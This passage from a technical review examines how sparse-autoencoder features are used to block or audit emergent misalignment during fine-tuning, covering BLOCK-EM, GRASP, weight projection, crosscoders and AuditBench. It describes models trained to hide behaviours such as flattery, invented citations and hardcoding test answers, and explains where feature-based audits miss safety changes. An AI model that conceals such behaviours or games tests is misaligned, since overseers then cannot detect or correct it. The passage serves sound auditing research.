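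Preventative steering in the intended direction also has problems. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) trained three models on data that encourage hallucination. At the strongest setting, 70% to 95% of the trait remained on their scale, yet the success rate of attacks from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, fell by 39 to 85 percentage points. For sycophancy, the effect on safety was smaller, and its direction depended on the model and the test. These are single runs, but they show that an intervention aimed at one trait can change another trait more than the one it targets, while coherence and exam scores barely change.

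### How much depends on the particular features

Penalising 20 random features did not reduce misalignment, but this is a weak control because most features in a large dictionary don't respond to this kind of training. In the four models that Vetter and colleagues studied, only 7 to 27% of features changed. If the proportion was similar here, a random set of 20 would contain about one to five features that the penalty could affect.

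A better comparison penalises the 20 features that shifted most, chosen without any steering tests. This reduced misalignment, but much less than the full procedure did. The full procedure keeps one group of features from rising and another from falling. Shuffling features between the two groups, or penalising only one group, also weakened the effect. So both the choice of features and the direction of the penalty matter.

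Vetter and colleagues ran a similarly strict control for steering. They compared features whose labels suggested jailbreaks, manipulation or mockery with features drawn at random from the 200 that had risen most. In three models, the random features produced coherent misaligned answers at average rates of 0.06 to 0.20%, compared with 2.2 to 4.6% for those chosen by label. The labels were therefore informative about the features' effects, but only a fifth of the features chosen by label induced emergent misalignment. An auditor relying on labels would have raised four false alarms for each correct one.

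The selected features also work as a group. As Ustaomeroglu and Qu increased the number of penalised features from 1 to 20, misalignment dropped sharply at about 13. Penalising only the three features added between 10 and 13 had little effect. An auditor who tested features one at a time would probably have concluded that none of them mattered much.

### The misalignment returns

All these results come from one epoch of training. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu kept training on the same data, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. A model trained for two epochs at λ = 3,000 gave misaligned answers about 32% of the time. The penalty stayed near zero throughout, so the 20 features were still blocked on the training answers.

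The paper considers three explanations. The features may have changed their meaning, so that constraining them no longer suppresses the behaviour. Training may have strengthened other directions at layer 20 that have the same effect. Or the layers after 20, which the penalty doesn't apply to, may have learned to produce misalignment by themselves.

The evidence that the features kept their meanings is fairly thin. Ustaomeroglu and Qu checked that the SAE still reconstructed layer-20 activations accurately after extended training, which shows that the dictionary can still describe them. But a feature could be reconstructed perfectly and have a different effect on the answer. Their experiment with frozen later layers provides some evidence about this, though they use it for another purpose. If layers 21 to 32 don't change, the same activation at layer 20 must still have the same effect on them.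 Misalignment still returned, so its return doesn't require a change in how later layers respond to the features. The features could still have come to appear in different contexts, because the earlier layers were free to change.

The same experiment is direct evidence against compensation by later layers, since frozen layers can't compensate. Ustaomeroglu and Qu also used *activation patching*, which copies activations from one model into another while it runs. At each step of writing an answer, they replaced the misaligned model's layer-20 activation for the newest token with the one the original model computed from the same text. Misalignment fell to 0%, with no incoherence and 2% refusals. The later layers kept all their training in this test, so the two experiments together show that changes after layer 20 are neither necessary nor sufficient for misalignment.

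A second patching test replaced activations only on the prompt, one layer at a time. Replacing them in layers before the twentieth reduced misalignment more than replacing them in later layers. Ustaomeroglu and Qu treat this as weak evidence, but it also suggests that earlier layers pass forward something that contributes to misalignment.

The original list missed some directions. Repeating the selection procedure on the misaligned model revealed 20 features at layer 20 that could still induce and repair misalignment. Their average score was 14 points, compared with 24 for the original set. Training with a combined list of 100 features from both searches kept misalignment consistently lower over several epochs but did not eliminate it.

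This explanation fits the results best, and it is geometrically plausible. An activation at this layer has 4,096 dimensions. Holding 20 feature readings fixed leaves it at least 4,076 dimensions to move in, and holding 100 fixed still leaves at least 3,996. Most of those movements probably have nothing to do with misalignment, but a few that do would be enough for training to produce it.

The evidence doesn't show where the missing directions are. They could be other features in the dictionary, which a longer list might cover, or lie in the reconstruction error, which no list of features covers. The patching test can't distinguish these possibilities because it replaced the whole activation. A simple way to find out would be to copy only the reconstruction error in one test and only the part that the features describe in another.

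The success of the 100-feature list also does not prove that the newly found features were responsible. Longer lists generally reduced misalignment, so a fair comparison would use 100 features from the first search alone. The near-zero penalty was measured on financial answers in the training data, but misalignment appears on other subjects. The original 20 features could have become stronger on those subjects without increasing the penalty. Measuring their strengths on the test prompts would show whether they did.

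### Training towards what the list omits

The same pattern appears in concept bottleneck models with incomplete concept sets, where removing a relevant concept usually increases leakage through the others. BLOCK-EM penalizes 20 ways of strengthening a character who gives bad advice, but the data still reward that character. Each further epoch is therefore another chance for training to strengthen the character in a way the penalty doesn't cover.

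Misalignment also returned in a different model under a different kind of block. In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) trained a 32B coding model on insecure code. One baseline used labelled answers to find a direction that separates misaligned from aligned activations, then removed that direction from each weight update. Their own method, GRASP, needs no labels. It fine-tunes the model once without protection, finds the main direction of the weight change in each adapted matrix, then starts over with updates along those directions blocked.

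The table also includes concept ablation fine-tuning, an earlier method that removes chosen directions from the activations during training. One version finds the directions with PCA and the other with an SAE. The misalignment figures exclude incoherent answers. The last column gives the share of coding answers that contain a vulnerability, which the data were meant to teach the model to write.

| Method | Misaligned answers | Vulnerable code |
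|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| Concept ablation, PCA directions | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| Concept ablation, SAE features | 2.4% | 87.3% |
| Labelled direction, 1 epoch | 0.6% | 78.8% |
| Labelled direction, 2 epochs | 3.3% | 93.6% |
| GRASP, 2 epochs | 0.0% | 86.2% |
| GRASP, 3 epochs | 0.0% | 92.3% |

With the labelled direction blocked, most of the misalignment returned in the second epoch, along with performance on the coding task. With GRASP, the model learned the task almost as well by the third epoch and showed no misalignment. Blocking a direction can therefore prevent misalignment for longer than it did in BLOCK-EM, at least on this dataset. Only the labelled direction after two epochs gave less protection than the SAE version of concept ablation, but GRASP's directions are unlabelled. On these figures, an auditor who wants a readable list of the blocked directions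 would have to accept less protection.

GRASP's effect was less complete on other data. When Gilligan-Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on right-leaning financial posts, GRASP cut the drift in the model's answers about politics by just over half.

Blocking much more can stop the misalignment completely, but it can also stop the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read identical answers under two descriptions of the speaker, one reckless and one careful, and used the main differences between the activations to define a small subspace. Removing this subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning lowered misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5%. Removing the persona subspace also lowered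 the model's score for following the bad training data from 0.90 to 0.

Nadaf points out that this score comes from the same alignment ratings as the main result, so the two can't vary independently. Still, being a reckless adviser on one subject may be part of being a reckless character. If so, a block can't prevent every way training could produce that character without also preventing the model from learning the task.

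Feature penalties may work better when the wanted task doesn't depend on the unwanted trait. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) penalizes the addition of SAE features during fine-tuning for image recognition. Models trained with this one-sided penalty performed better on unfamiliar kinds of images than models trained with a sparsity penalty. Training a model to classify photographs creates little pressure to get around the restriction.

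Nadaf also tried removing the same subspace from the weight updates instead of the activations. Misalignment was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the restriction. GRASP also restricts weight updates and succeeds, but it takes its directions from a weight change that has already produced the misalignment. A direction that identifies a behaviour in the activations may be of little use for predicting which weight changes will cause it.

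## Projecting a finished weight change onto feature directions

Nadaf's attempt to remove a subspace from the weight updates had almost no effect on misalignment. Lei and colleagues fine-tuned a model in the ordinary way, then kept only the part of the weight change that lay along chosen decoder directions, and most of the benefit of fine-tuning disappeared. They conclude more generally that feature directions are unsuitable for filtering weight changes.

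This kind of projection would be very convenient for auditors if it worked, because a developer could train a model by any method and then delete whatever part of the weight change had no label. The experiment is only weak evidence that it can't work, because the printed formula would discard nearly all of a weight change even with a perfect dictionary.

### Number theory with and without the projection

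Lei and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B-IT, an instruction-tuned model, on 3,865 number theory problems using rank-16 LoRA. The weight change, ΔW, is the trained weights minus the original weights. To decide where to apply ΔW, they divided each SAE feature's average strength on number theory by its average strength on other subjects, and scored each layer by its highest ratio. Fourteen of the model's 34 layers scored at least 4.

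They then added ΔW to the original weights of those 14 layers, either whole or after projection, and tuned a scale factor separately for each version. The table gives accuracy on 540 number theory problems and on all 5,000 problems in the test, which covers seven branches of mathematics. The share kept is the norm of the projected change divided by the norm of ΔW.

| Change added to the original model | Share kept | Number theory | All seven subjects |
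|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 29.6% | 40.0% |
| Whole change, all 34 layers | 100% | 30.0% | 38.8% |
| Projected change, 16,384 features per layer | 2.1% | 33.9% | 41.0% |
| Projected change, 262,144 features per layer | 3.5% | about 31.9% | not reported |
| Whole change, 14 selected layers | 100% | 39.4% | 45.6% |

For the larger dictionary, the paper reports only a test statistic, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 31.9%. This dictionary, 16 times as large, kept slightly more of the change but did no better. The paper calls the share kept "energy", but that word usually refers to the squared norm, and by that measure the two projections kept only 0.04% and 0.12%.

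Lei and colleagues compare each edited model with the original. The unprojected change passes this test (z = 3.41) and the projected change doesn't (z = 1.50), but that doesn't establish that the two edited models differ from each other. Comparing them directly gives

z = (0.394 − 0.339) / √(0.394 × 0.606/540 + 0.339 × 0.661/540) ≈ 1.9.

This falls just short of the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level. The gap is 30 problems out of 540. But across all 5,000 problems, the same calculation gives a z of about 4.6, so the unprojected change was almost certainly better. Both calculations treat the two models' answers as independent, although the models answered the same problems. A paired test would be more suitable, but it requires results for individual problems.

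### What the formula keeps

The paper prints the projection as

Σⱼ (dⱼᵀ ΔW dⱼ) / (dⱼᵀdⱼ),

where the sum runs over the decoder directions dⱼ of the features that respond most to number theory. Each term is a single number, so the sum is a number too, and nobody can add it to a weight matrix. The most natural repair, for directions of length 1, multiplies each term by the matrix dⱼdⱼᵀ:

Σⱼ (dⱼᵀ ΔW dⱼ) dⱼdⱼᵀ.

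The number dⱼᵀ ΔW dⱼ measures how much more strongly the new weights write feature j when they read feature j. Useful learning will often connect two different features. Suppose fine-tuning teaches a layer to write "modular arithmetic" when it reads "remainder", and the two directions are perpendicular. The terms for both features are then zero, so the repaired formula deletes the whole change, even though its input and output both have accurate labels. A dictionary of 16,384 features allows about 268 million pairs of input and output features, but the formula includes only the 16,384 that pair a feature with itself.

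Such a projection should keep √k/d of the norm of a random d × d matrix. The matrix has d² entries of similar size, and k matched pairs of perpendicular directions pick out k of them. In Gemma-3-4B, d is 2,560. A milder projection that restricts only the weights' outputs, and not their inputs, should keep √(k/d) by chance.

| Projection | Directions | Share of the norm expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
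| Matched input and output | 3 | 0.07% |
| Matched input and output | 24 | 0.2% |
| Matched input and output | 2,560 | 2.0% |
| Output only | 1 | 2.0% |
| Output only | 3 | 3.4% |
| Output only | 24 | 9.7% |
| Output only | 2,560 | 100% |

With matched pairs, projecting onto even a complete set of 2,560 directions would lose 98% of the norm. Those directions can describe every possible activation, so the loss would come entirely from the formula.

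It isn't clear which row applies to the experiment. The paper lists between 4 and 24 number theory features in each selected layer. That is surprisingly few, because its definition should include any feature even slightly more active on number theory than elsewhere. The paper also calls its projections "rank-3" without defining the term. If that means the output-only version with three directions, projecting onto the larger dictionary's features kept about as much of the weight change as random directions would, and the smaller dictionary's features kept somewhat less. Matched pairs with so few features would have kept far less than the reported shares.

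None of these readings provides much evidence for the paper's explanation, a geometric mismatch between activations and weights. Testing it would require projecting the same ΔW onto an equal number of random directions. The projected change may also have failed because it was too small, since after scaling it was about 54 times smaller than the unprojected one. Enlarging the projected change to the same norm as the unprojected one, or shrinking the unprojected one to 2% of its size, would separate these two explanations.

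A mismatch is also avoidable in principle. Decoder directions can describe what a matrix writes, and a second dictionary can describe what it reads if its input and output are at different places in the model. Wang and colleagues successfully trained adapters that start from decoder directions, which is evidence against an intrinsic mismatch.

### Choosing layers instead

Lei and colleagues recommend using SAEs to decide which layers to edit, then adding the unfiltered weight change to those layers. In their results, this works much better than editing every layer. But the layer score seems to be a poor measure of how much each layer matters. When they left out layers 30 to 32, which include the highest-scoring layer in the model, accuracy on number theory stayed at about 38.9%. When they left out layers 14, 15 and 24, which had only just passed the threshold, it fell to about 31.7%. A comparison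 with random sets of 14 layers would show how much the SAEs contribute.

This method also lacks the main advantage of feature-level edits for auditing. An auditor can see which layers changed, but the change within each layer is no easier to interpret than any other LoRA update.

### Lasting edits to image classifiers

Feature directions can guide permanent weight edits in a simpler setting. Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, trained a sparse autoencoder on the last activation of an image classifier, just before the layer that turns it into class scores. To suppress a feature, the method shrinks the weights that read the coordinates the feature uses:

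w′ᵢⱼ = wᵢⱼ × max(0, 1 − α|cⱼ|).

Here wᵢⱼ is the weight from coordinate j to class i, cⱼ is coordinate j of the feature's decoder direction, and α is the strength of the edit. Changing the minus sign to a plus strengthens the feature.

In a network that sorts photographs into ten classes, suppressing a "church" feature reduced accuracy on churches to nearly zero and hardly affected the other classes. The results were similar with a different network design and with ten autoencoders trained from different random starts. On a dataset with 100 classes, where more classes share features, the side effects were larger.

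This edit avoids two difficulties that Lei and colleagues faced. The edited weights take as input exactly the activation that the autoencoder describes, and the method rescales existing weights instead of filtering a change that training has already made. The method therefore shows that features can be used to make lasting edits, but not that they can describe what fine-tuning did. Flovik leaves edits to deeper layers for future work.

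Even here, the edit affects more than the feature it targets. Suppose the activation is (4, 1), a class has weights (1, 1), and someone suppresses the toy feature with direction (0.6, 0.8) at α = 1. The weights become (0.4, 0.2) and the class score drops from 5 to 1.8. But any other feature that uses the first coordinate, such as "medicine", also loses 60% of its influence on that class. Flovik saw a possible case of this when suppressing a "tower" feature. Accuracy fell for petrol pumps, some of which look like towers, but it also rose slightly for chain saws, which an auditor would not have guessed from the label.

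The method provides a useful measurement of the value of α at which suppressing a feature cancels a class's score, about 1.67 in the toy case. A class with a low threshold depends heavily on one feature. The network still recognised churches after "tower" was suppressed because it also recognises them in other ways. Two other methods, one of which steers the same features while the model runs, suppressed classes about as well, so the advantages of Flovik's edit are that it is permanent and provides this measurement, not that it gives better control.

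### Structure in the reconstruction error

A better projection formula would still depend on the dictionary. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) found a lot of structure in SAE reconstruction error, which would matter little if it were random noise. They used a linear formula to predict the error from the original activation, on about 247,000 activations from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. For a typical SAE, the formula predicted about half of the error, although the figure ranged from 15% to 72%. It predicted the error's size better, explaining 70% to 95% of the variation.

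The predictable part of the SAE's error probably contains features that the SAE has not learned yet, and it shrinks as dictionaries grow. In the middle layers, at a fixed number of active features, the unpredictable part stayed roughly constant as dictionaries became many times larger. Larger and smaller SAEs also reconstructed mostly the same tokens poorly. A better method of choosing feature strengths reduced the total error by 3 to 5% but barely changed the unpredictable part.

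Both parts affect the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size, so neither is harmless. Wider dictionaries should reduce the gap, but Engels and colleagues expect a remainder that width alone won't remove. A sum of decoder directions can still express this remainder, but it would include too many directions for an auditor to read.

### Features that fall silent

A dictionary feature can also have the right label but fail to activate when it should. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a feature in Gemma 2 2B that responds to words starting with S. It detects them fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.81 (a combined measure of false alarms and misses, where 1 is perfect), but it does not activate on the word "short". A feature for "short" activates instead, and its decoder direction includes some of the "starts with S" direction. When Chanin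 and colleagues removed that component, ablating the "short" feature no longer had much effect on the model's ability to name the first letter.

They call this *absorption*, and it results from how SAEs learn. Every instance of "short" starts with S, so a faithful description needs two active features, one for the word and one for its first letter. If the "short" feature includes both directions, the SAE can reconstruct the activation equally well with that feature alone. Training rewards using fewer active features, so it favours the misleading description. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and it was worse in wider dictionaries and in those with fewer active features.

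A related effect, *splitting*, divides one concept among several features, such as one for words starting with "L" and another for words starting with "l". Splitting is less troublesome because an auditor who finds both features can treat them as a pair.

Absorption could easily mislead a safety audit. Suppose the "dangerous request" feature does not activate on questions about nerve agents because a "nerve agent" feature has absorbed it. If fine-tuning weakens the model's ability to recognize danger on that subject, the list will show a change to "nerve agent" and none to "dangerous request". A penalty that holds "dangerous request" steady would not catch the change either.

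*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes the main remedy, the Matryoshka SAE, which trains several nested dictionaries. The first few features must reconstruct the activation on their own, and so must each larger group that contains them. This encourages the early features to stay general. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites tests on Gemma 2 2B in which the design substantially reduced both absorption and splitting. *Gemma Scope 2*, whose dictionaries Lei and colleagues used, already includes Matryoshka training.

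The remedy may have a cost. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, study the opposite failure, in which specific concepts lose their own features to a general one. Suppose k kinds of weapon are active at once, each consisting of a shared "weapon" direction plus a separate part of length a, and the SAE pays a penalty λ for each active feature. Describing each kind separately costs kλ. Using only the shared direction costs λ + a²k, because the separate parts go into the error. The shared description is cheaper when

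λ > a²k/(k − 1).

With a = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 for two kinds of weapon and 0.33 for four. In a Matryoshka SAE that reserves a feature for the shared direction, Zhang and colleagues expect the separate parts to disappear once λ exceeds a², which is 0.25 here. Protecting general features could then mean losing specific ones sooner. Their synthetic data match the theory closely, but their evidence from a real model is indirect and comes from Pythia-160m, which is very small.

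Context can also turn features off. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) compared the features active on a noun with those active on the same noun after up to five adjectives. In Gemma 3 models, some of the noun's original features disappeared when adjectives were added. For example, a feature active on "shovel" may be inactive on the same word in "yellow shovel". A feature that an auditor has checked on plain requests may therefore be inactive on a more detailed version of the same request.

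### A different list from each training run

Two SAEs trained on the same model and data, but from different random starting points, don't learn the same set of features. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports that only 30% of the features in a 131,000-feature dictionary for Llama 3 8B appeared in both runs. Two auditors using different SAEs could therefore describe the same edit with largely different lists of features, and both lists could be arithmetically correct.

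Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and checked how often each feature had a close match (a cosine of at least 0.7) in the other runs. In the table, a feature is stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. Explained variance measures how well the SAE reconstructs the activations. TopK SAEs keep a fixed number of the strongest features on each token, hierarchical TopK trains one dictionary for several such numbers, and JumpReLU SAEs use learned thresholds.

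| Type of SAE | Active features per token | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty on total strength | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| Hierarchical TopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

Among SAEs with similar numbers of active features, those that reconstructed activations best were the least stable. More training improved stability at first, but about 8% of TopK features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. A new dictionary built from the features that recur across runs was more stable and reconstructed activations almost as well. An auditor could build one too, but would need to train several SAEs.

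The unstable features mattered little for reconstruction or for predicting the next token, and many responded to fragments of words. As a group, they covered much the same subspace in every run, so an auditor could report a change to the group even if its individual features differed between runs. But these measurements average over ordinary text, in which safety concepts are rare. Unstable features were rare too, active on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44% for stable ones.

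### Rare and dangerous concepts

SAEs tend to miss rare features, as their training objective would suggest. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) measured this with artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, some of them thousands of times as common as others. Four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them, including the Matryoshka type, recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, while TopK recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones. The artificial features had random directions, and real ones may be easier to learn, but the experiment shows that a good reconstruction score is little evidence that an SAE has learned rare features.

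Standard tests of real dictionaries might not reveal the problem. Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs while holding parts of them at or near their random starting values. On a test of how well labels describe features, these restricted SAEs scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. On a test of targeted edits, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72. Gerasimov and colleagues found that SAE features from an untrained GPT-2 model could still receive convincing labels, but few reappeared in a second run. Checking whether a feature recurs is therefore a useful addition to checking its label.

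There is little evidence on how well SAE features cover safety. In *Safe-SAIL*, Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe safety as a low-frequency domain and note that nobody had determined which SAEs represent it in most detail. They trained their own set and explained 1,758 safety-related features, after reducing the cost of explanation by 55%. The four domains are pornography, politics, violence and terror, which leaves out deception, sycophancy and cyberattacks. We also can't tell from the number of features found how many are missing.

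Some rare dangers have their own features. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) ranks features by their connection to safety, and its top features include "references to biological weapons and related events" and "references to torture and related themes". The feature numbering implies that the dictionary has at least 130,000 features, so large dictionaries can evidently cover quite specific subjects.

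But nearly all these labels name subjects. If the first label is accurate, its feature would be active on a disarmament treaty, a history of the Cold War, and a request for instructions. Safety training has to teach the model to treat the request differently from the other two. A dictionary could lack a feature for that difference even if it had one for every dangerous subject.

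## Fine-tuning without a bottleneck and reading the change afterwards

Gaps in a dictionary do the most harm when training has to act through the dictionary. A developer can instead let training change any weight and use the dictionary only to compare the model before and after. The usual method is to run both models on the same prompts, encode their activations with one SAE, and subtract each feature's average strength before training from its average afterwards. The OpenAI team found the toxic persona feature in GPT-4o in roughly this way.

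The SAE's reading of a change can differ from an adapter's own list of edits. In the toy dictionary, an adapter can get the effect of raising "dangerous request" by raising "medicine" and "numbered lists". Its list then leaves out "dangerous request", but the SAE's reading shows all three features rising, however the adapter recorded its edit.

### Reinforcement learning on mathematics

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems, rewarding it only when its answer was correct and inside a required tag or box. They saved 13 versions of the model, from before training to step 600, and trained one SAE with 12,288 features on activations from all of them. A shared SAE can learn features that appear only during the model's training. It also keeps each feature's direction fixed across versions, whereas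 separately trained SAEs would number their features differently.

Only about ten features changed much. The ones that rose respond to arithmetic operators, the edges of formulas, paragraph breaks and the start of a new step. The ones that fell respond to the objects and units in a problem and to connecting text. Du and colleagues then added the decoder directions of the rising features to the original model.

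| Model | Correct and in the required format | Correct in any format | Used the required format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Original with steering | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

These rates are consistent with a test of 120 problems. If the test was that size, training raised the number of rewarded answers from 6 to 21, but correct answers only from 33 to 37. The model had mainly learned to present answers in the required format, and an auditor could reasonably have guessed this from the feature list. Steering did slightly better than training, although according to the paper's abstract, steering accounts for about 80% of the gain.

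Reasoning was harder to explain through features. With another 2,000 steps of training, the share of correct answers in any format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. Du and colleagues found a group of features that the trained model needed for arithmetic. Ablating them cut accuracy on school mathematics from 35.8% to 24.2%, while ablating a group of formatting features changed it by less than a point. But setting the arithmetic features to a target strength in the original model recovered only about 6 of the 34 points that training had added in a comparable test. Reading the change can therefore identify features that a new skill depends on, but activating those features may not be enough to reproduce the skill.

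The reading is also incomplete. The dictionary left 52% of the variance in the original model's activations unexplained, and 54% after training, so the finding that ten features account for most of the change applies only to the half it describes. The activations came from the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The list of features also depends on the dictionary. When the team trained other types of sparse SAE on the same activations, the rising directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.30 across dictionaries, well above the 0.05 expected by chance but far below the 0.7 that Gerasimov and colleagues required for a match.

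The choice of prompts also affects what an audit finds. In one heavily trained run, the model's answers to its training problems shrank from 205 tokens to 9, because it had learned to earn the reward by writing only a bare answer. Its answers to other problems stayed at their normal length. An auditor who compared features only on those other problems would probably have missed the change.

### Similar activations, different features

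*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) fine-tuned all the weights of Gemma 3 1B on four tasks, one at a time. The SAEs came from *Gemma Scope 2* and were trained on the original model. The table shows the cosine similarity between the model before and after training, where 1 means no change in direction.

| Training task | Layer 7, activations | Layer 7, features | Layer 22, activations | Layer 22, features |
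|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical relations between sentences | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| School mathematics | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Calling software tools | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

Chopra concludes that meaning changes substantially even though the activations stay stable. This may be right, but the activations are less stable than a cosine of 0.96 suggests. At that cosine, the difference between two activations of equal length is 28% as long as either one.

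A large constant part in every activation would also keep the cosine high. Suppose the first coordinate is 10 on every token, and an activation goes from (10, 1) to (10, −1). The cosine is 0.98, but the only coordinate that carries information has changed sign. An SAE subtracts a learned offset before it computes feature strengths, so its features can reveal a change that barely affects the cosine. But an SAE also sets weak features to zero, so even a small, meaningless change can switch some of them on or off. There is no control with a random change of the same size, so we can't tell how much of the drop in feature similarity is specific to fine-tuning.

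Chopra also claims that safety training mostly changes early layers, unlike training on the other tasks, citing 30 switched features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22 after training to refuse harmful requests. But these counts include only the ten most frequently switched features for each unusual direction of change, so they show only that three directions qualified at layer 7 and one at layer 22. In the table, feature similarity fell much further at layer 22 than at layer 7 for this task, as it did for the others, which is evidence against the claim.

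After the model was trained on refusals, another language model classified only two of the 30 features at layer 7, and none of the ten at layer 22, as related to safety. The other labels concerned reasoning, layout, code and unrelated trivia. This fits the earlier prediction that a safety change will often appear under the wrong labels. Another explanation is that the original model could already refuse, so the training may mostly have changed how it worded its refusals.

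### Does alignment make dictionaries worse?

An auditor could train a new dictionary on the fine-tuned model instead of reusing an old one. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) did this in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* for three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, after training them with several preference methods, including DPO and SimPO. They report that alignment makes SAEs slower to train and less accurate, and describe this as a tension between better behaviour and easier interpretation.

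Their own figures give little support to this as a general rule. Reconstruction error fell for Qwen3-4B after four of the five methods in their results table and hardly changed for SmolLM3-3B. The large increases were in Llama-3.2-3B, where the error rose from 0.0044 to more than 0.06 with two methods. But those figures compare layer 11 of the original model with layers 24 and 25 of the trained ones, because the team chose a layer for each model separately. Only three comparisons use the same layer before and after training, and two of them involve KTO, which trains on single responses marked good or bad instead of on pairs.

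| Model and method | Layer | Error before | Error after | Explained variance before | Explained variance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B, KTO | 19 | 0.0024 | 0.0024 | 94.4% | 94.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, SimPO | 11 | 0.0044 | 0.0047 | 93.3% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, KTO | 24 | 0.5019 | 0.5289 | 94.1% | 93.8% |

By these figures, alignment barely degrades a new dictionary. But the published settings are hard to reconcile with the results. Training on 200,000 tokens in batches of 2,048 takes 98 steps, fewer than the 100 stated for warm-up alone, and the paper discusses a feature numbered 15,132 in a dictionary that is supposed to have only 4,096 features.

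### One dictionary for two models

A *crosscoder* is a dictionary trained on both models at once. Each feature has two decoder directions, one for rebuilding the original model's activation and one for the fine-tuned model's. If the directions have lengths b and a, the ratio

ρ = a / (a + b)

is near 0 for a feature that only the original model uses, near 1 for one that only the fine-tuned model uses, and 0.5 for one that both use equally. The angle between the two directions shows whether training has rotated the feature. This should suit an audit well, because a crosscoder can learn features that the original model lacked and mark them as new.

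Unfortunately, some of the features that look new are artefacts. Sinha and colleagues cite a finding that the pressure for sparsity can make a shared feature seem to belong to one model. A simple case shows how this could happen. Suppose a concept contributes an amount c to a model's activation, and training picks the decoder length w that minimises

(c − w)² + λw.

The best length is c − λ/2, where c is the concept's contribution, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 1, a concept that contributes 0.4 in the original model and 2 in the fine-tuned one gets lengths of 0 and 1.5. An auditor would conclude that fine-tuning had created the concept, when it had only strengthened it.

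Sinha and colleagues tried to limit the problem by forcing 6% of features to be shared, but their results have other weaknesses. About 95% of the crosscoder features were dead by the end of training. In 17 of 18 comparisons, a feature counted as exclusive to the aligned model if its ρ was above 0.5, the value for a feature that both models use equally. A feature with a length of 1.02 in the aligned model and 1.00 in the other would therefore count as new. They conclude that KTO adds useful features while DPO rotates existing ones, but an auditor shouldn't rely on that without stricter cut-offs.

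### Looking for hidden behaviours

In the studies so far, researchers examined what changed inside a model and knew what the training was for. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested whether features help an auditor who doesn't know. They gave each of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations. They then trained the models not to admit to the behaviour. The auditor, an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and submitted ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

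The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. With that tool, a second model wrote up to 100 varied openings, and the audited model continued them as plain text, outside the chat format. Two similar tools reached 53.2% and 51.6%. None of these three tools uses the model's internals. SAE features provided little benefit for any of the team's four training methods.

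Features did help in some cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only in conversations about specific laws. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs without the SAE and in 8 of 16 with it, because features about AI governance and criticism of government prompted it to ask about policy. Two of the tools that work from text alone each found it in 15 runs. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that contained the expected test answers. The SAE's features included a clearly relevant one for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

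In both cases, the labels named a subject but didn't describe what the model did with it. Features therefore seem more useful as hints about where to look than as evidence of what a model does. Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents to use their tools better, so the low benefit may be partly due to the agent's limited ability.

*AuditBench* applied its SAE tool only to the finished model, so it does not directly test before-and-after reading. The tool listed the strongest features on 50 general prompts, most of which were presumably strong in the original model too. Subtracting the original model's feature strengths would remove much of this overlap. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which an agent compared activations before and after fine-tuning and identified the subject of the training data much more accurately than agents that only prompted the model.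 They warn that such narrow fine-tuning may leave clearer traces than ordinary training.

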